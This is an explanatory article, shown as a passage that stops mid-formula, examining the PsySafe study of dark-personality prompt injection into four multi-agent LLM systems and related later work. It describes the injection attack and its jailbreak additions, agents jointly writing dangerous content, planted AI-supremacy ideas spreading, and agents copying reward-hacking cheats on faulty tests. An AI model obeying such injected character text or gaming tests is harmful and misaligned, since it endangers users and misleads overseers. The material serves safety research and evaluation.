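# What the PsySafe study found about dangerous behavior in groups of AI agents

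## What did the PsySafe study test, and how did it measure danger?

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when someone gives a harmful personality to AI agents that work together. The researchers inserted text describing such a personality into four agent systems, gave the systems both ordinary and harmful tasks, and counted how often the agents wrote something dangerous. They reported that agents behaved dangerously together, that agents often became less dangerous as the conversation went on, and that agents whose answers to a personality questionnaire indicated darker traits acted more dangerously.

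The paper has nine authors. Zaibin Zhang, the first author, and Yongting Zhang contributed equally, and Jing Shao is the corresponding author. All three list the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as an affiliation, and the author list also includes people from Dalian University of Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China. Zhang and colleagues released a preprint in January 2024 and published the final version that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. The *Zaibin Zhang* page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists later multi-agent work, including OASIS (2024), a simulation of social interaction among one million agents.

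### The four systems

A language-model agent is a language model with a role and standing instructions that speaks or acts on its turn. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages to complete a task. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *AutoGen* that this is appealing partly because chat models respond to feedback, so one agent can propose something and another can criticize it. Each agent in their design keeps a record of the messages it has sent and received, and writes its next reply from that record. This matters for safety because a harmful message from one agent becomes part of what the next agent reads.

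Camel is the simplest of the four systems. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) describes how it works. A person assigns roles to two agents, an optional extra agent makes the task more specific, and then the "user" agent gives instructions that the "assistant" agent carries out. PsySafe's printed transcripts follow this pattern. The task specifier speaks once at the start, and then the user and assistant agents alternate for three rounds, taking one turn each per round.

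AutoGen is a toolkit for building conversations between agents, whose roles the user has to choose. Zhang and colleagues used a planner, which was told to write plans and leave the solutions to others, and an assistant that responds to the planner. These two agents also talked for three rounds.

By contrast, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) modeled MetaGPT on a software company with five employees on an assembly line. The Product Manager writes requirements, the Architect turns them into a design, the Project Manager hands out tasks, the Engineer writes the code and the QA Engineer tests it. They pass documents down the line instead of chatting. PsySafe covers one round and only the first three employees, so it leaves out the Engineer, who would have written the program. Its transcripts call the three Alice, Bob and Eve, names that *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive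 Task Graphs* (2026) matches to the Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager in MetaGPT's original release.

AutoGPT differs from the other systems tested. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) describes it as an autonomous agent for decision-making tasks, and PsySafe's own survey of earlier work calls it a single-agent system. In the PsySafe transcripts, one round has two steps. The system first turns the user's request into a name, a description and a list of goals for an agent, and that agent then writes out its reasoning, a plan and some criticism of the plan. The study seems to count these steps as two agents. For AutoGPT's single round, it reports a lower rate of joint danger than of any danger, which is only possible if each task had more than one output to judge. Still, danger in both steps is weaker evidence of agents acting together than danger from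 both agents in a conversation, since the second step inherits its goals from the first.

| System | Whose outputs count in a round | Number | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | User agent, assistant agent | 2 | 3 |
| AutoGen | Planner, assistant | 2 | 3 |
| MetaGPT | Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager | 3 | 1 |
| AutoGPT | Goal-setting step, acting step | 2 | 1 |

The paper also mentions *AgentVerse* (2023), another framework for groups of agents, but only as related work, and reports no PsySafe results for it.

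### The tasks and the inserted text

The full set has 859 tasks, of which 200 are harmless, such as building a web application that displays air quality data or a platform where historians can share animations. The other 659 ask for something dangerous and fall into 13 categories. Malware is the largest (91 tasks), followed by illegal activity (83), physical harm (77), fraud (70), privacy violations (57), economic harm (47), hate speech (45) and pornography (33). The remaining categories are government decisions (32), financial advice (32), health consultation (31), political lobbying (31) and legal opinion (30). Some of the dangerous tasks come from AdvBench, an existing collection of harmful requests, and human annotators sorted them into these categories.

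The financial advice, health consultation and legal opinion categories are milder than the rest. Together they contain 93 tasks, or 14% of the dangerous set by the paper's counts. An agent could fully answer a legal question without writing anything a reasonable judge would call dangerous. A system's score below 100% on dangerous tasks may therefore be partly due to the mildness of some tasks rather than to refusals.

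The main comparison ran all four systems on the full set under three conditions:

- **No injection.** The agents get the task and their normal instructions.
- **User-input injection.** The added text arrives along with the user's request, so it reaches the agent that deals with the user most directly. The paper calls this the "HI Attack", for human input.
- **Combined injection.** The added text is in the user's request and also in the agents' standing instructions. The paper calls this the "HI-Traits Attack".

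The added text is mainly a description of a bad character, based on the dark side of six dimensions of human morality from psychological research. It also includes an instruction that pushes the agent to answer in character and, for dangerous tasks, a scripted conversation that disguises the request's purpose. These additions are closer to ordinary jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get around a model's safety training. A gap between the injected and uninjected runs therefore measures the combined effect of the character description and these additions. Comparisons between harmless and dangerous tasks under injection are also a little hard to interpret, because the inserted text changes along with the task.

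Unless stated otherwise, the agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The study's other experiments used AutoGen and a small set of 125 tasks, 60 harmless and 65 dangerous. In these experiments, the researchers removed parts of the inserted text one at a time, varied where they inserted it (including only in the standing instructions, or again after every agent's turn), and tested several defenses.

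PsySafe also compared ten underlying models this way: GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, Gemini Pro, three sizes of Llama 2, Vicuna and InternLM. Unlike the others, Claude 2 was given an extra jailbreak prompt to get past its defenses. Because the task set is small, one harmless task moves a rate by 1.7 percentage points and one dangerous task by 1.5, so differences of a few points between models reflect two or three tasks.

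### The two danger rates

Most safety tests of language models evaluate a single reply. A conversation between agents has many replies, so Zhang and colleagues defined one rate for how often something dangerous came up and another for how often all the agents went along with it.

Let $P$ be the set of tasks and $N$ the number of agents. Let $f_{p,r}^{(i)}$ equal 1 if the judge calls agent $i$'s output on task $p$ in round $r$ dangerous, and 0 if the judge calls it safe. The joint danger rate for a round is the share of tasks in which every agent's output was dangerous:

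$$\text{JDR}(r) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \prod_{i=1}^{N} f_{p,r}^{(i)}$$

The product is 1 only when every term in it is 1, so a single safe output brings it to 0. The process danger rate is the share of tasks in which at least one agent's output was dangerous:

$$\text{PDR}(r) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \max_{i} f_{p,r}^{(i)}$$

A single dangerous output is enough for a task to count toward the process rate. The formula gives a separate process rate for each round, but the results tables report only one per condition, so a task presumably counts if any agent wrote something dangerous at any point in the conversation.

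An invented example with four tasks, two agents and one round makes the difference easier to see.

| Task | Planner | Assistant | Counts toward joint rate | Counts toward process rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dangerous | Dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| B | Dangerous | Dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| C | Dangerous | Refuses | No | Yes |
| D | Safe | Safe | No | No |

The joint rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and the process rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If the assistant had also refused task B, the joint rate would drop to 25%, but the process rate would stay at 75% because the planner's dangerous text would still be there. The paper's appendix includes a real case like task C, an AutoGen transcript about the historians' platform in which the planner proposes something deceptive and the assistant declines in every turn. The paper presents this transcript as an example of dangerous behavior, and it counts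 as dangerous under the process rate.

This means the process rate can be near 100% even if half the agents refuse everything. It also means the process rate for a whole conversation can never fall as the conversation continues, whereas the joint rate can fall from one round to the next.

Both rates depend on how many outputs are judged, which is a problem for comparing systems. Suppose every output in every system had an independent 30% chance of being dangerous. Two agents talking for three rounds produce six outputs, so their process rate would be $1 - 0.7^6$, or about 88%. Three agents talking for one round would have a process rate of $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. The joint rates would be 9% per round for the pair and just under 3% for the trio. The rates differ even though the agents are equally dangerous in both cases. Real agents read each other's messages, so their outputs are not independent,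 and the true distortion could be larger or smaller. But some of any gap between systems such as Camel and MetaGPT will come from the number of outputs judged. Comparisons between conditions within one system don't have this problem.

### Who decided what was dangerous

PsySafe used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label each output as either dangerous or not dangerous. The labels did not measure severity, so a vague plan to mislead a website's visitors scores the same as usable malware.

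"Dangerous" in PsySafe therefore describes text. Some of these systems can do more than write. Wu and colleagues explain that AutoGen includes a type of agent that executes code suggested by the others, and the AutoGPT transcripts include plans to search the web. But neither danger rate measures whether an agent carried out a harmful action or whether its plan would have worked. A rate of 90% means that the judge flagged something in 90% of the conversations, not that 90% of the tasks ended in harm.

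In the main comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo both powered the agents and judged whether their behavior was dangerous. As a check, a human evaluator judged the AutoGen conversations on the small set under combined injection by whether the content posed a risk to society or humanity. On harmless tasks, joint danger rates across the three rounds ranged from 45.0% to 50.0% by the model's verdicts and from 48.3% to 55.0% by the human's. On dangerous tasks, the ranges were 21.5% to 38.4% for the model and 24.6% to 40.0% for the human. The process danger rates were identical.

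These gaps are small. In each round, the human found two or three more cases of joint danger than the model did among the 60 harmless tasks, and one or two more among the 65 dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model classifying some hazardous content as safe. If that holds generally, the published joint rates are slightly too low.

This check is weak, though. The paper describes only one evaluator, whose only stated qualification is a bachelor's degree, so we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed. The check also compares only totals, which can be similar even when two judges disagree about which conversations were dangerous, and the paper doesn't report agreement on individual outputs. The check covers only combined injection, where nearly every conversation contained something dangerous, so a false alarm would rarely change the process rate. Nobody checked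 the runs without injection by hand, and in those runs a judge that was too quick to call text dangerous would raise the baseline and make the injection's effect look smaller than it was.

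## How often did agents behave dangerously together?

Without any inserted text, the agents almost never behaved dangerously together. The joint danger rate was zero on harmless tasks in all four systems and at most 2.5% on dangerous ones. Under combined injection, the joint rate on harmless tasks ranged from 2.1% in MetaGPT to 66.8% in AutoGPT. The table gives the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on the full set. The joint rates come from the first round, the only one available for all four systems.

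| System | Injection | Harmless tasks: process | Harmless tasks: joint | Dangerous tasks: process | Dangerous tasks: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | None | 5.6% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| | User input | 94.9% | 2.0% | 85.2% | 5.5% |
| | Combined | 98.0% | 40.3% | 96.8% | 32.3% |
| AutoGen | None | 2.0% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| | User input | 99.5% | 30.6% | 76.9% | 25.5% |
| | Combined | 100.0% | 51.0% | 97.7% | 13.6% |
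| MetaGPT | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 2.3% |
| | User input | 2.6% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 16.3% |
| | Combined | 57.0% | 2.1% | 80.8% | 33.4% |
| AutoGPT | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| | User input | 94.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% | 74.1% |
| | Combined | 94.9% | 66.8% | 95.3% | 73.6% |

Combined injection produced at least one dangerous output in about 95% of tasks or more in every system except MetaGPT. All the agents behaved dangerously in the same round much less often, and this rate depended heavily on the system and also on the underlying model. In AutoGen, on the small set of harmless tasks, the rate was 76.6% with Vicuna, 50.0% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and zero with GPT-4 Turbo, even though the GPT-4 Turbo agents produced at least one dangerous output in 83.3% of tasks.

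The joint rates are reported to a tenth of a percentage point, but they are not that stable. For AutoGen under combined injection, the rate on dangerous tasks was 13.6% on the full set but 38.4% on the small set. The small set takes five tasks from each of the 13 categories, which gives rare categories more weight. But even the rarest category has only 1.7 times its weight in the full set, so this can't lift the expected rate above about 23%. On harmless tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave a small-set joint rate of about 38% in their January 2024 preprint and 50.0% in the final version, without explaining the change. Gaps of about ten points between conditions may therefore mean little, though the gap between MetaGPT and AutoGPT is far too big to dismiss this way.

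### The authors' explanations

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents become safer when they get an openly dangerous task, because the task triggers the model's safety mechanisms. Under combined injection, two of the four systems fit this explanation: the joint rate was lower on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones for Camel (32.3% against 40.3%) and AutoGen (13.6% against 51.0%). But it was higher on dangerous tasks for AutoGPT (73.6% against 66.8%) and much higher for MetaGPT (33.4% against 2.1%). Under user-input injection, only AutoGen had a lower joint rate on dangerous tasks.

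For AutoGen, an experiment on a small set of tasks gives better evidence than the main table. In one run, the researchers left out the scripted conversation that normally disguises dangerous requests, so the agents got essentially the same text for both kinds of task. The joint rate was 16.9% on dangerous tasks and 50.0% on harmless ones, so openly dangerous requests probably made AutoGen's agents more cautious. The researchers point out that every AutoGen agent sees the user's request and so has a chance to refuse it.

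MetaGPT may show the opposite pattern because its Architect and Project Manager mostly write technical documents, such as lists of program files. For a task like improving a social media site, a file list can easily be harmless even when the Product Manager's goals are harmful. But an accurate file list for a program that steals personal information describes the theft.

PsySafe attributes MetaGPT's relative safety to its step-by-step reasoning format, in which an agent analyzes the question, thinks, chooses an action and observes the result. But the study never ran MetaGPT without this format, or another system with it. AutoGPT also writes out its reasoning, and it had the highest joint danger rates of the four systems.

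MetaGPT also has three agents to corrupt instead of two. Its process rate on harmless tasks under combined injection was 57.0%. Three independent agents would produce that rate if each were dangerous 24.5% of the time, and all three would then be dangerous in 1.5% of tasks, close to the actual 2.1%. The number of agents is therefore enough to explain why, when any agent was dangerous, all three rarely were. It doesn't explain why each agent was dangerous so much less often than in AutoGPT, and the reasoning format is only one possible reason.

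### Did danger pass from one agent to another?

Zhang and colleagues say the agents collaborated to generate dangerous content. But two agents may both behave dangerously because one influenced the other or because the researchers altered both.

The study's best test of this is Camel under user-input injection, where the inserted text reaches only the first agent, the task specifier. That agent rewrites the request for the user and assistant agents. On harmless tasks, the process rate was 94.9% and the joint rate was 2.0%. Altering the first agent nearly always led to something dangerous in the conversation, but it almost never made both of the other agents behave dangerously in the same round.

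This is evidence against easy spread, but partial spread could have been common. If the assistant followed a dangerous brief in half the tasks while the user agent stayed safe, the joint rate would still be near zero. The paper doesn't give a danger rate for each agent, or say whether the specifier's own output counts toward the process rate. If it does, the 94.9% could come almost entirely from the specifier, the agent that received the text.

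With user-input injection alone, however, AutoGPT's joint rate on harmless tasks was 60.2%, nearly as high as with combined injection. The two steps had very different average scores on the personality questionnaire in this condition, which suggests that the injected text had altered only one of them. If so, the acting step often followed goals that the first step had made dangerous. But the paper doesn't specify whether the acting step could also see the user's request, so that step may have read the injected text directly.

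The high joint rates under combined injection are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't plainly say which agents' standing instructions they changed, mentioning only "the agent's system prompt". On the project's repository page, they list the attack without naming the agents it alters, and say they are still organizing the code. Camel's agents had high and nearly identical questionnaire scores on harmless tasks in this condition, which suggests they all got the injected text. If so, Camel's 40.3% joint rate mostly shows that agents become dangerous together when several of them are altered.

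In AutoGen, the joint danger rate also depended on how the text was injected. On the small set's harmless tasks, it was higher when the agents had more direct exposure to the text. The rate was 16.6% when the text was only in the standing instructions, 38.3% when it came only with the user's request and 50.0% with both. Repeating the user-input text after every agent's turn raised the rate from 38.3% to 68.3%. On dangerous tasks, the same repetition lowered the rate from 13.1% to 6.2%, which fits the authors' view that openly dangerous material makes AutoGen's agents more cautious.

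### How much joint danger would chance produce?

Agents that ignore each other will still sometimes be dangerous in the same round. For AutoGPT, the published rates are enough to estimate how often, because it has only two agents and one round. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of tasks in which each step was dangerous, $P$ the process rate and $J$ the joint rate. Adding $a$ and $b$ counts the tasks with joint danger twice, so $P = a + b - J$. Under combined injection on harmless tasks, the average individual rate was therefore

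$$\frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{P+J}{2} = \frac{94.9\% + 66.8\%}{2} \approx 80.9\%$$

Two agents acting independently at that rate would both be dangerous in about 65.4% of tasks. The actual joint rate was 66.8%, which is 1.4 percentage points higher. In AutoGPT's other three injected conditions, the same calculation gives differences of 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. The joint rate alone is therefore little evidence of coordination.

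It doesn't rule out influence either. The calculation assumes both steps were equally dangerous, which may not be true. The same two published rates would fit a system in which the first step was dangerous in 94.9% of tasks and the second was dangerous only when the first had been. When nearly every task contains something dangerous, the joint rate isn't enough to tell influence from coincidence.

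On dangerous tasks, MetaGPT's agents appear to have behaved dangerously together more often than chance would predict. Under combined injection, their process rate was 80.8%. If the three agents were equally dangerous and acted independently, their joint rate would be about 7.6%, but it was 33.4%. Dangerous content in one agent's document may have influenced the agents that read it. The gap could also arise because some tasks invite more danger than others. Even if no agent read another's work, all three might write dangerous documents in response to a malware request and none might do so for a legal question.

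We can't tell whether working in a group changed how dangerous the agents were, because the researchers didn't also test the agents alone. They could have given one agent the same text and tasks without any teammates, then compared its danger rate with that of the same agent in a group.

### Which parts of the inserted text mattered?

With the full text, AutoGen's process rate on the small set's harmless tasks was 100% and its joint rate was 50.0%. Without the personality description, the process rate fell to 3.3%, or two tasks in 60, and the joint rate fell to zero. A popular jailbreak prompt from the internet produced no danger on harmless tasks. The personality description clearly led agents to turn ordinary requests into harmful ones.

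When the researchers kept the personality description but removed a further instruction to comply with it, at least one AutoGen agent wrote something dangerous in 85.0% of tasks (the process rate). Both agents were dangerous in the same round in only 1.6% of tasks (the joint rate), or one task in 60, even though AutoGen shows both of them the user's request, including the personality description, and lets them read each other's messages. Joint danger in AutoGen seems to have depended more on the instruction to comply than on a shared bad character or a teammate's bad example.

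### Later experiments on spread

A better way to detect spread is to alter one agent and observe the unaltered ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *NetSafe* with groups of six agents that exchanged answers over ten rounds. When one attacker spread false information about simple facts, the other agents' accuracy fell from 95.03% to 66.80% in a star-shaped network, but only from 93.46% to 84.18% in a chain. The researchers also used PsySafe's dark-trait text to make an attacker spread harmful content, with all the agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These groups stayed safe overall, which the researchers attribute partly to the safety of the individual agents. This suggests that PsySafe's high joint rates depended on exposing more than one agent to the text.

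Interacting with badly behaved agents can still change how an agent describes itself. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five-round games in which each could cooperate with the others or exploit them. In some games, all three were told only that they were competitive players. In others, one player got these default instructions, one was told to value cooperation, and one was told to win by any means, including deception. Before and after each game, the researchers asked the default player whether it agreed with statements reflecting 12 traits. They ran more than 3,500 games across four models and all conditions.

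Four of the traits were antisocial, such as Machiavellianism and a belief that the ends justify the means. The table shows the average change across those four traits, in percentage points, calculated from the figures that Chang and colleagues published.

| Model | Three default players | One default, one benevolent, one malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 |
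| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial even without a malicious player, so the competitive games probably caused some of the shift. Mixed groups made both models considerably more antisocial, especially Llama, but had almost no effect on the other two models. Repeating the default player's instructions made the shift worse. Reminding it of traits it had shown before the game cut Llama's rise in Machiavellianism from 36 points to 4. These are changes in what agents said about themselves, though, and an agent that agrees with a Machiavellian statement won't necessarily act on it.

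*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked at what agents wrote in their own memory files. The researchers planted an idea in one of six coding agents, which could spread it only through direct messages. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones such as a love of whales, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread. The researchers had refined the planted text over successive generations to make it spread, so their results are mainly about what a determined attacker could do.

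Agents may find unfinished work harder to resist than an idea. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of tasks where they inherited unsafe work in progress. The study did not show a chain reaction among agents acting on their own.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of spread, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They could submit honest code, report the faulty test, or break the rules by writing code designed to pass it. Unlike PsySafe, this study also tested agents working alone, and 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions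 and see whether each had been accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison appears to use records that live teammates had produced, so some of the gap may come from problems that tempt every agent to cheat. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by controlling what was in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to it raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The 44% starting rate is probably due to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, so a short instruction had a large effect even without a teammate, as in PsySafe.

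Agents seem to have learned how to cheat from the cheats they saw, as well as that cheating was allowed. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Over three rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying doesn't explain all of this cheating, because in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from zero to 14%. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating after three rounds was only 12%.

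Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other models did copy it, but it is unclear how far that result extends to the kind of danger PsySafe measured. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and getting around a broken test is a much smaller step than helping someone write malware.

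## Did the agents correct themselves?

As conversations went on, the agents usually became less likely to all behave dangerously in the same round. When the inserted text was in the user's request, both AutoGen agents behaved dangerously in 25.5% of dangerous tasks in the first round but 4.2% in the third. Zhang and colleagues call this self-reflection and argue that dangerous content builds up in the agents' memory until it triggers the model's safety training.

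The table gives the joint danger rates on the full set for Camel and AutoGen, the two systems that ran for three rounds.

| System | Injection | Tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | User input | Harmless | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| | | Dangerous | 5.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| | Combined | Harmless | 40.3% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| | | Dangerous | 32.3% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| AutoGen | User input | Harmless | 30.6% | 22.9% | 19.9% |
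| | | Dangerous | 25.5% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| | Combined | Harmless | 51.0% | 43.8% | 41.3% |
| | | Dangerous | 13.6% | 9.4% | 7.5% |

Seven of the eight rates ended lower than they started. The human evaluator's joint rates on the small set also fell from round to round, so the fall wasn't caused by the model that judged the outputs.

The timing fits the paper's explanation less well. All eight rates fell between the first and second rounds, but three of Camel's four then rose slightly. If accumulated danger were the trigger, its effect should have grown by the third round. However, the agents most prone to refuse may have done so before then.

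### What the transcripts show

The joint rate can fall without introspection, in the sense of an agent looking back at what it wrote and changing its mind. It would also fall if just one agent wrote something harmless, which might happen because that agent received a different request or had finished the task and moved on to pleasantries.

In the AutoGen transcript about the historians' platform, the planner responded to the assistant's first refusal by saying it understood the decision and offering to help with ethical requests instead. The planner changed course only after another agent objected, and it never withdrew its deceptive plan. This conversation did not contribute to the fall in joint danger, because the assistant refused in the first round.

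One Camel transcript comes closer to self-correction. In a task about identity theft, the assistant followed two dangerous instructions before refusing the third. But the third instruction was on a different subject, and the assistant said nothing about its earlier answers, so it may have refused only because it found the new request worse.

### Where the pattern fails

The ten-model comparison used AutoGen, combined injection and the small set. Each cell gives the joint danger rates for rounds one, two and three.

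| Model | Harmless tasks (%) | Dangerous tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 3.1, 0.0, 0.0 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 61.6, 51.6, 58.3 | 36.9, 38.4, 40.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.0, 46.6, 45.0 | 38.4, 27.6, 21.5 |
| Claude 2 | 13.3, 0.0, 1.7 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 41.7, 43.3, 45.0 | 50.7, 53.8, 23.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0, 1.6, 0.0 | 13.8, 10.8, 4.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6, 13.3, 8.3 | 21.5, 15.4, 13.8 |
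| Llama 2 70B | 20.0, 13.3, 10.0 | 6.2, 9.2, 3.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6, 88.3, 90.0 | 60.0, 66.2, 70.8 |
| InternLM 20B | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 1.5, 0.0, 0.0 |

Between the first and third rounds, the rate of joint danger fell in 12 of the 20 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in three. Most of the rises were tiny. GPT-4 0613's rise on dangerous tasks, for example, was only two tasks. Vicuna was the exception, with eight more harmless tasks and seven more dangerous ones ending in joint danger. Its agents seem to have settled into the harmful character instead of dropping it.

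The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless tasks also differ between the two versions of the paper, though the dangerous-task rates and questionnaire scores are the same in both. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported that the joint rate rose from 38.3% to 40.0% and then 41.6%. In the final version, it fell from 50.0% to 46.6% and then 45.0%. The rise amounts to two tasks and the fall to three, so neither version gives much evidence of self-correction.

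### Did repeating the inserted text keep the agents dangerous?

Alternatively, the inserted text may have lost its influence as the conversation grew. If so, repeating it should keep the agents dangerous. Zhang and colleagues injected the text repeatedly on the small set, which tests this prediction.

| Where the text went | Harmless tasks (%) | Dangerous tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User's request, once | 38.3, 23.3, 15.0 | 13.1, 2.6, 2.6 |
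| User's request, repeated | 68.3, 56.6, 53.3 | 6.2, 3.1, 0.0 |
| Standing instructions only | 16.6, 15.0, 21.6 | 4.6, 3.1, 3.1 |
| Both, once | 50.0, 46.6, 45.0 | 38.4, 27.7, 21.5 |
| Both, repeated | 71.6, 61.6, 73.3 | 44.6, 10.8, 3.1 |

The results on harmless tasks partly support the idea that the text's influence fades. The joint rate fell by about 60% over three rounds when the text came once with the user's request, but by only about 20% when it was repeated. However, the rate did not fall overall when the text was only in the standing instructions. These come before everything else, so their influence should fade at least as fast.

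Repetition had a very different effect on dangerous tasks. When the text was repeated in both places, joint danger fell from 44.6% to 3.1%, or from 29 tasks to two. Fading can't explain this drop, since the agents kept getting fresh copies of the text. Nor can it explain why AutoGen's joint rate on the full set's dangerous tasks fell from 2.5% to 0.5% without any injection. PsySafe's own explanation fits both drops better.

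However, that explanation doesn't fit the harmless tasks under the same treatment. Both agents wrote dangerous text in most of those conversations, so a lot of it had accumulated, yet the joint rate was 73.3% in the third round. An openly harmful request seems to have mattered more than the accumulation of harmful answers.

The table's row for a single injection in the user's request needs some caution, because its dangerous-task rates probably cover only part of the small set. The rates aren't possible shares of 65 tasks, but they all match whole numbers of tasks out of 38. Out of 38 tasks, the fall from 13.1% to 2.6% would be from five tasks to one.

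### How quickly do instructions fade?

Language models can stop following their instructions in long conversations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French. They used test questions to check whether one copy still followed its instructions at each point in the conversation. Both Llama 2 70B and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Llama 2 also gradually adopted its partner's instructions. If PsySafe's agents also adopted their partners' instructions under combined injection, that could have kept them dangerous, because those partners may well have had the harmful character too.

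The likely cause is attention, which sets how much weight a model gives earlier text when it writes the next word. The weights add up to 1, so weight on new text leaves less for old text. If a model weighed everything equally, instructions of length $s$ in a conversation of length $t$ would get $s/t$ of the attention, a share that shrinks as the conversation grows. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains drift this way, and its causal experiment also points to attention. In a smaller Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues found that the instructions' share stayed almost constant while the model was writing and dropped sharply between turns.

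They also reduced the drift by directly raising the instructions' share of the attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. A share of 4% becomes 20% when $k$ is 0.5. Repeating the instructions helped too, although Chang and colleagues found that repetition made their game-playing agents drift more.

A model can become safer as its assigned character fades, even if nothing harmful has built up in the conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters, including a vampire, to seven models and held conversations of more than 100 rounds with them. The conversations were interviews or everyday requests, with safety questions inserted at ten points. At first, the models were more willing to answer unsafe questions in character than without one. As the characters faded, the models refused more of these questions and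 ended up closer to their normal behavior. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless questions, so not all of the extra refusals reflected better judgment.

PsySafe's conversations were much shorter than those in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, which didn't test again after the opening until around round 11. But fading can happen sooner. *Rhea* (2025) gives an example in which a model follows a simple formatting rule in its first reply and breaks it in the second and third. Fading may therefore have contributed to the fall on harmless tasks, but it doesn't fit the results for Vicuna, because fading should have moved its agents back toward ordinary work.

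### Did one agent follow another's refusal?

The planner in the historians' transcript seems to have backed down because the assistant refused. If this was common, joint danger might have fallen because agents conformed to each other.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, PsySafe's default model, did not conform especially strongly in a later experiment, where agents in groups chose between two arbitrary letters after seeing everyone else's choice. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (first released in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*) that groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached agreement, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo might still have yielded to a refusal, though, because a refusal comes with reasons and an arbitrary letter doesn't.

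A single participant can sway more recent models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models to choose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after seeing what others had supposedly chosen. If one other participant chose a word that the model sometimes used, the model picked it 22 percentage points more often. The models almost never moved toward a word with a very different meaning, even when ten participants chose it. If refusals work similarly, one agent's refusal would mostly sway a teammate that was already close to refusing.

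Other experiments disagree about how common conformity is:

- All eleven models in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) conformed, according to the literature review in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), but larger models were more independent.
- *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed only 10.4% of the time if they were reliable at the tasks, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's classic experiment. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest.
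- *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no conformity in two Llama models and gpt-oss-120b. Naming the experiment in the prompt made gpt-oss-120b conform, but not the Llama models.

Conformity can also pull agents away from the positions they would normally take. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They found that the probability of an agent choosing the first opinion closely followed

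$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

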